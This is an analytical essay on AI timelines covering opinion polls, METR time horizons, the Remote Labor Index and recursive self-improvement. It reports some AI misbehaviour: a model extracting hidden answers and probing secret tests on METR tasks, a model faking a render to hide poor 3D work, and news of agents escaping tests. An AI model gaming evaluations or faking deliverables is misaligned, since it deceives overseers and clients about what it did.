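YouGov, a polling company, has mostly asked whether AI will overtake people, rather than when. For *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), it asked 20,810 US adults how likely AI was to "eventually" become more intelligent than people. Well over half thought this was likely or had already happened, and 15% weren't sure. The question set no deadline, so people who expect this in 2027 and people who expect it in 2227 could both answer "very likely".

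YouGov has also asked roughly 1,000 American adults twice a year since January 2021 which statement they most agree with: most robots are already more intelligent than humans, robots will be able to become so in the future, or they never will. Respondents can also answer "none of these" or "don't know", according to Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026). Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that this is one of very few polls that track opinion over years.

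A British version, YouGov's *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, surveys about 2,000 adults at a time. In October 2023, half of them thought that robots would be able to overtake humans in the future, 19% thought the opposite and 18% didn't know, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023). That leaves at most 13% who thought robots had already overtaken humans. The wording probably keeps this number low, because a person might believe that a chatbot is cleverer than most people but not believe it of "most robots", a phrase that also brings to mind vacuum cleaners and factory arms.

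Asking about AI's *thinking* gives a very different result. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports a July 2026 poll of 1,110 US adult citizens. In it, 33% said AI can currently think better than the average person, 25% said about the same, and 29% said worse. So 58% believed AI already thinks at least as well as an average person. This falls slightly short of believing that general AI exists, since most jobs take more than thinking and many definitions require more than an average person's ability. Still, many of these people could reasonably answer "it's already here" if asked about human-level AI without a definition.

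Respondents' views of AI's ability varied by task. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% considered AI better than humans and 18% considered it worse. For complex reasoning, 33% considered it better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% considered it better and 37% worse.

Some of the answers reflect people's opinions of other humans more than their opinions of AI. Americans chose AI as the better thinker over Donald Trump by 52% to 19% and over Barack Obama by 37% to 27%. AI's lead was 4 percentage points over the average person, 13 over Democrats and 15 over Republicans. Since the average person can hardly be a much better thinker than both Democrats and Republicans, respondents were apparently using the question to criticize the other party.

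A different poll comes closer to a forecast of intermediate AI, because it asks about particular kinds of work and gives a date. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, Americans said how capable AI would be "a decade from now" compared with people who do each task professionally:

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating languages | 57% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
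| Predicting the weather | 48% | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Creating software | 44% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Predicting the stock market | 41% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 38% | 26% | 21% | 15% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 32% | 23% | 32% | 14% |

These people expected AI's abilities to be uneven, with translation well ahead of medicine. Nearly two-thirds expected it to program at least as well as professionals. But when AI researchers were asked in 2023 which occupations would be among the last to be fully automated, they most often named computer and mathematical ones. The public may be underestimating how hard programming is, or the researchers may have overestimated the difficulty of their own work.

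### The same questions for experts and the public

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public, experts and superforecasters the same question in its LEAP survey. They forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

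All three groups also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026. Here they nearly agreed. Combining the two answers, and assuming that each group meant the middle of the year it named, shows how fast each one expected progress to be afterwards:

| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Implied doubling time between those dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
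| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | about 7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 15 months |

The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the public's medians imply one doubling in eight months and then one roughly every seven years. People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth can't fully explain this slowdown, because even linear growth, at another hour and a half every eight months, would bring the horizon to eight hours in spring 2029. Some respondents may have expected AI progress to stall. Others probably never compared their two answers. The medians also come from separate questions, so few respondents may have held both views.

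On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already slightly longer than the median member of the public expected by the end of the year.

Karger and colleagues found that the groups differed much less when everyone was given the same detailed scenarios for 2030. They told respondents to judge what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it, and to count an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human. The median respondent in each of the five groups, including the public, expected substantial advances by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year.

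Part of that agreement may come from the format. People with no settled opinion who read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios can easily put most weight on the moderate one, and so match the economists' forecasts closely without knowing much about AI. But the descriptions at least ensure that everyone is forecasting the same thing.

AI researchers and the US public also gave similar dates for AI with subjective experience when they shared a definition. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups the same questions about AI that has experiences of its own, and each group's median year for a 50% chance was 2050. This isn't a date for general AI, because an AI could have experiences without being very capable, or the reverse. But it shows that the public doesn't give earlier or later dates than researchers on every question about AI.

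### How the public can look both faster and slower

In these polls, the public gives early dates for undefined terms and a late date for an exact technical test. The same people could give both answers. Someone who thinks of AGI as a better ChatGPT might expect it in two years. Asked about eight-hour software tasks at 80% success, the same person has to imagine an AI getting through a programmer's whole working day without help, which sounds much harder.

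If the public has a modest idea of AGI, that would also explain why it expects AI to have less impact than experts do. LEAP asked its panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

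The way pollsters calculate a median can make the public look more impatient than it is. Suppose 100 people say when general AI will arrive:

| Answer | Number of people |
| --- | --- |
| It already exists | 25 |
| In 5 years | 22 |
| In 10 years | 8 |
| In 30 years | 10 |
| Never | 35 |

If the pollster leaves out "never" and counts "already exists" as zero years, the median of the remaining 65 answers is five years. The headline would be that the public expects general AI in five years, although only 22 people gave that answer and 60 said it already exists or never will. Including "never" as the latest possible date raises the median to ten years.

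Leaving out "never" can even make opinion appear to move in the opposite direction. Suppose the 18 people who said 10 or 30 years switch to "never". The public is now more sceptical, but 25 of the 47 people who still give a date say that general AI already exists, so the median falls from five years to zero. With "never" included, the median would be "never".

Pauketat and colleagues excluded "never" answers when they calculated the AIMS medians, so the medians of two and five years describe only the people who expected these kinds of AI to exist eventually. The study of subjective experience avoided this problem because respondents separately estimated the probability that such AI would never exist. A median can also hide divisions among experts, such as the researchers in the Cybernews poll who said that AGI was already here.

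Rounding can also make the median unstable, because people who are guessing tend to say 5 or 10 years and hardly ever 7. With "never" included, the median in the table is ten years. If four of the people who said "never" changed their answer to five years, the median would drop to five. A pollster could then report that the public's timeline had halved in a year, even though only 4% of the sample had changed their answer.

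### Careless and contradictory answers

People with no firm opinion may agree with whatever a pollster suggests. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports a survey in which 61% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have thought both at least somewhat likely.

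Such answers can be consistent, because "somewhat likely" might mean a 40% chance, and a person can give 40% to each of two outcomes that exclude each other. But a headline based on either number alone would mislead. YouGov's robot question avoids this problem by having people choose one statement, though their answers don't show how confident they are.

Some respondents also pay little attention. Zhang and Dafoe gave people terms such as "robotics" and asked which technologies used them. Some people didn't pick industrial or social robots, and GovAI's *Appendix C* links such omissions to inattention, measured by how long people took to complete the survey. Careless answers are much harder to spot when the question is about AI in 50 years, because no answer is obviously wrong.

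The choice of panel also affects the results. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* compares a nationally representative sample from the polling company Ipsos with one from Prolific, a website that many academics use to recruit participants. The Prolific users were better educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI, and they saw less risk in it even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. Experience with AI may well affect the dates people give too. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, heavy users were more likely than others to say that AI already outdoes humans at each kind of question.

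### Pace and worry in autumn 2026

Polls from September and October 2026 show that many Americans were worried about AI and wanted AI companies to slow down. The polls followed a summer of news about AI agents breaking out of tests and attacking real companies.

- **AP-NORC:** 64% said that AI was developing "too fast", as Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports.
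- **Quinnipiac:** 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked what US companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated.
- **CBS News:** most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they preferred slowing development to stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026).

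In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said that AI development was too fast and 30% said the pace was fine. These answers don't show when people expected AGI, because they compare the speed of AI with the speed each person would like. A retired teacher who expects AGI in 2060 might say that AI is already moving too fast because of what chatbots have done to homework, while a programmer who expects it in 2028 might think the pace is fine. The rise from 49% to AP-NORC's 64% isn't reliable evidence of a trend, because different organisations ran the polls.

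Polls about whether anyone *should* build advanced AI also don't measure when people expect it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked Americans about "expert-level" AI. A majority said either that nobody should ever develop it or that nobody should develop it until it was confirmed to be controllable and safe (*FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis*, 2025). People can oppose a technology because they expect it next year or because they dislike the idea of it ever existing.

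Groups with similar forecasts can also prefer different policies. In the Chicago study, the public and the economists expected similar economic growth, but the public supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income, while only 13.7% of economists favoured the job guarantee and 37.4% the basic income. What people want the government to do about AI is therefore a poor guide to how capable they think it will become.

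Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans in March 2026 said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This is the closest that a poll question on pace comes to a forecast, though it is about the past. The result suggests that their earlier expectations were too slow, but it doesn't show when they now expect general AI, because a person whose date had moved from 2100 to 2060 would give the same answer as one whose date had moved from 2035 to 2028.

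## Whether test results carry over to unsupervised work

Most forecasts of general AI within a few years extend a trend in test scores, on the assumption that an AI that passes harder and harder tests could also do the corresponding jobs unsupervised. People who doubt that assumption tend to expect a long intermediate stage in which AI keeps improving on tests but companies still need staff to direct it and catch its mistakes.

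AI systems have quickly come to do well on hard tests, as GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 show. But a computer can mark both tests, and reinforcement learning works less well where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

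### How reliability compounds

Suppose a project consists of ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview performed at roughly this level on METR's tests, where its 80% horizon was about three hours. If a person checks every result and sends back the failures, and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the project takes 12.5 attempts on average instead of ten. If nobody checks, the agent has to get all ten tasks right the first time, which has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of happening. The agent is therefore very useful for this project only if someone checks its work.

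To finish 80% of such projects alone, the agent would have to succeed at about 97.8% of the tasks, which means cutting its failure rate to a ninth of its current level. It could also reach 80% by catching its own mistakes. If it noticed and fixed half of its failures, its chance of finishing the project would rise to 35%, and if it fixed nine out of ten, to about 82%.

This is why a 50% time horizon is a poor guide to unsupervised work. *tdko's shortform* points out that on METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours.

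Random slips alone would produce a smaller difference between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its chance of success would be 0.5^(t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. That chance is 80% when t is 0.32h, so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, it was less than a fifth. Models apparently fail some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. Trying again doesn't help with those tasks, so the figure of 12.5 attempts is optimistic.

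### Problems with the time horizon

METR's set of tasks is now too easy for the best models, and some of them also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimate of its horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts:

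| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust, but the standard method makes the most sense for unsupervised work. A customer who wants a working program has no use for one that only passes the tests, and without a supervisor, nobody would notice the difference until later.

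Other doubts about the time horizon matter less to forecasts. METR treats the time a task takes a person as exactly known, although some estimates rest on very few attempts or on guesswork. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of 2.3 times shifts a forecast by about five months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a more serious bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out.

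Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster than it was in 2023 and 2024, when models were moving through the easier range. It can't explain the growth since February 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached a one-hour horizon by then.

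The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* emphasises that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. That result appears to come from METR's original 2025 study, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and newer evidence has to come from other kinds of test.

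### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on freelance work that clients paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project, and earned more than $140,000 in total. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

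When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six of 240. Less than eight months later, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but only 15.8% corresponds to a whole number of projects, 38 of 240. These results predate Astra's release.

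Both camps can use these numbers. An AI that fails five projects out of six is far from replacing freelancers. But the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in eight months, and another sevenfold rise would take the score to about 58% in early 2027. Some of the rise came from better working conditions, since the newer agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a separate critic agent that sent work back for revision. A company automating a job would provide all of this too, so the higher scores fairly measure what AI can do, but the models themselves probably improved less than sevenfold.

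The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models and then applied to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D bathroom model, which was actually crude and misshapen. Catching this required opening the 3D file in the proper software, which current agents do badly. Agents can't correct work they can't inspect, so this weakness limits unsupervised work more than a low score alone would suggest.

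Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. Current models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore doesn't describe this kind of work, and a 40-hour horizon in programming doesn't imply that AI can do a week's work in architecture.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed RLI and two similar tests and found the tasks too self-contained to show that. Somebody had already found the client, agreed on the brief and collected the files.

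Astra improved much less on other work-like tests than on mathematics and unfamiliar games. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it met every criterion on 31% of attempts at a test of reasoning about professional documents, compared with 27% for Sol. On a set of tasks from 44 occupations, it scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, which means Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took only 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task, not because it is less capable.

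### Research without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a gap between doing tasks and doing a job. The study tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and graphics chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

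One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Their ideas also resembled the authors' early ones. But the agents lacked judgment about which ideas to pursue and for how long. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

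The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. An agent's own review process never recommended acceptance. But in unsupervised work, noticing a problem is useful only if the agent then responds sensibly, and these agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have changed the experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But some of the failures didn't depend on taste. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. The standard was also high, since many human researchers never publish at NeurIPS. The study is therefore better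 evidence that agents couldn't replace a good researcher in mid-2026 than that they couldn't replace an average one.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their judgment therefore lagged even as their time horizons in programming kept growing.

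### Evidence from inside companies

Tests of any kind leave open what happens in ordinary work, and a few companies have begun to publish records of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

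Success also varied a lot with the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He estimates that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

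Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and someone who already knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. At four months per doubling, AI performance on real work would then trail its test results by about seven or eight months.

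The growth rate matters more than the gap, and OpenAI's figures give very different rates for the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's curve, fitted to the two rows of the table with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. But the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curve far below the two-hour tasks in the table. If they are roughly right, agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail but kept making mistakes on short ones. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

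These records also come from a company describing its own product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an outside study that covers a longer period. It tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each one's output before and after they started using AI. In June 2025, the company's head of technology told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) they completed each month.

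The company reached its target after ten months, when output per active developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. After He and colleagues removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods estimated increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The increase doesn't seem to have come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size.

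By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Output rose by a factor of 1.46, which is what one would expect if AI had taken over roughly a third of the work. If it had taken over 90%, the developers could have produced about ten times as much. People still had to decide what to build, explain it to the AI and deal with the results, so AI's share of the code is a poor guide to how much of a job it can do alone.

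In the same study, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some of the best evidence so far that AI's work can hold up with less checking. But reversals don't capture undiscovered bugs or code that will be hard to maintain, and a human author was still responsible for each change. The gain was 44% in newer parts of the code but only 12% in parts from before 2022, and that smaller gain might have been due to chance.

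He and colleagues regard this company as close to a best case, because it placed no limits on spending and encouraged staff to experiment. On the other hand, their data end in April 2026, so they cover Opus 4.6 but none of the stronger models that followed. At Anthropic, which uses newer models, human researchers still controlled the work in November and used AI largely as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

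AI has at least improved at more than programming. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from a US government list of job tasks. They found that AI mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If companies were only training models to pass tests, progress would probably be patchier. However, the study covered separate tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it doesn't show whether AI could combine them to do a whole job.

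### A measurement that would settle it

Nobody has yet published the experiment needed to resolve this dispute. A company would take tasks from its normal workload before anyone had judged whether AI could do them. It would randomly assign some to an unsupervised agent and the rest to employees, with the same deadline and files. Experts who didn't know which was which would grade the results, then check again six months later for hidden faults. Some tasks would have to last weeks and have no clear definition of success. The company would repeat the experiment with each new generation of models and report the task lengths at which agents succeeded 80% and 99% of the time.

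The trend would matter more than the first result. If the 80% horizon in real work was 16 minutes in October 2026, as Naam estimates, it would have to double a little over nine times to reach a working month of 167 hours. Agents would get there in late 2029 if real work kept pace with METR's tests, at about four months per doubling, or at the end of 2032 if each doubling took eight months. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as OpenAI's figures suggest, doubling every 19 months, they would get there in about 2041.

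## Whether AI speeds up its own development, and what slows it

Each of those dates depends on the doubling time staying fixed. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could shrink, and the intermediate stage could end much sooner than it would on current trends. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

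People now usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. METR (2026) notes that some apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for AI that improves without human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps improving faster and faster even if companies add no more researchers or chips. They show that fully automating AI research, which Good thought sufficient, doesn't guarantee this.

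### When the gains compound

The loop works like this:

1. AI does research work, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The research produces better algorithms, so the same chips can train a better model.
3. The better model speeds up the next round of research.
4. The easiest improvements have gone, so the next round also needs more research.

Progress accelerates only if the gain in step 3 outweighs the added difficulty in step 4. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling makes research 1.7 times as fast, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.7, or 10.6 months. If research becomes only 1.3 times as fast, it takes 13.8 months.

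| Speed-up from each doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 times (accelerates) | 12 months | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 1.3 times (fades) | 12 months | 13.8 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 43.5 |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take 8.5 years in total. In the second, the company would complete just under six in that time. Progress could still be fast in the second case, but only if the company kept buying chips and hiring people.

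Nothing real can become infinite in 8.5 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If developers always need some minimum time to train and test a new model, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it won't become infinite on any particular date.

### How strong the loop is now

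Cunningham and colleagues use three numbers to estimate the strength of the loop. The first is the difficulty of research. The efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about a doubling of effort. The second is how much a model gains from better algorithms. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much each point adds to research, and they found almost no direct evidence for this.

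They therefore calculated how large the third number must be for efficiency to keep doubling at the same speed with no extra staff or chips. Research productivity would have to double with every 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear speed-up from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, and the next doubling takes about a third longer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

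This estimate is very rough and could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR's own research has shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Engineers' speed is only one part of research effort, which also includes the chips used for experiments.

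But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the speed-up went from two to four over the last four points, the recent gain was 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the 9% average would exceed it. But research effort may have more than tripled, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

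Naam is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas 9% is more than half of Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. How much time AI saves could explain the whole difference. If AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast over those 16 points, instead of four times, the loop would be five to ten times too weak by their threshold too.

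### Why research speeds up less than its tasks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 64 days, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the other 60 days would remain. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has run into this limit because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

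Experiments may limit progress more than code review does, because faster programming doesn't shorten a training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI proposed ten times as many experiments, most would have to wait for chips.

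Better judgment could partly make up for a shortage of chips. A researcher whose ideas work twice as often needs half as many experiments for the same progress. Some improvements, such as giving a model better tools, also need little computing power to test. How far researchers can make up for scarce chips in these ways is one of the main questions in the debate. One study tried to measure this from companies' spending on staff and chips, but its findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

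AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If half the cost of training comes from software that AI can improve and half from software it can't, overall efficiency can at most double, however good AI gets at the first half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again.

Even a lasting acceleration might not produce general AI, since AI needs only the abilities useful in AI research to speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow areas such as software and mathematics than across the whole economy. AI's abilities would then become more uneven, and AI could remain between narrow and general even during very fast progress. Like Kokotajlo, Cunningham and colleagues allow that such a system might then find a way for models to learn on the job.

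### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026). Each kind of work gets a level from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, Claude does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, but no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

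Anthropic rated its own work, and the index measures how much of that work Claude does, not how fast the research goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still save little time if people spent long hours checking it. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

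Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that by November, Anthropic had acknowledged that its pace of progress could be twice what it was in 2024 and 2025. He says this largely meets Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. But Raj reports that Anthropic uses the term for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously, and a doubled pace doesn't show that a model can do this.

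The November statement also makes a different comparison from the August one. Anthropic has far more chips and staff than it had in 2024, so its pace could have doubled for reasons other than AI. METR, which saw unpublished data from Anthropic, concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

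As a rough calculation from those figures, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. That is consistent with both of Anthropic's statements. Spread over the 16 points, this speedup is about 3% per point, a fifth of Cunningham and colleagues' threshold and close to the more optimistic end of Naam's range. As before, the average could hide a much steeper rise in recent months.

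METR's report is better evidence than the public had in the summer, because it goes some way towards separating gains due to AI speeding up its own development from gains due to computing power, data and human researchers. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, didn't separate them, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Marcus called that piece a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself, and people at Anthropic still direct the research.

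On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. High-level planning still made up a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher that would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

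By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. If an agent's day were as productive as a person's, OpenAI would have about four times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because people will spend more of their time on whatever AI does worst.

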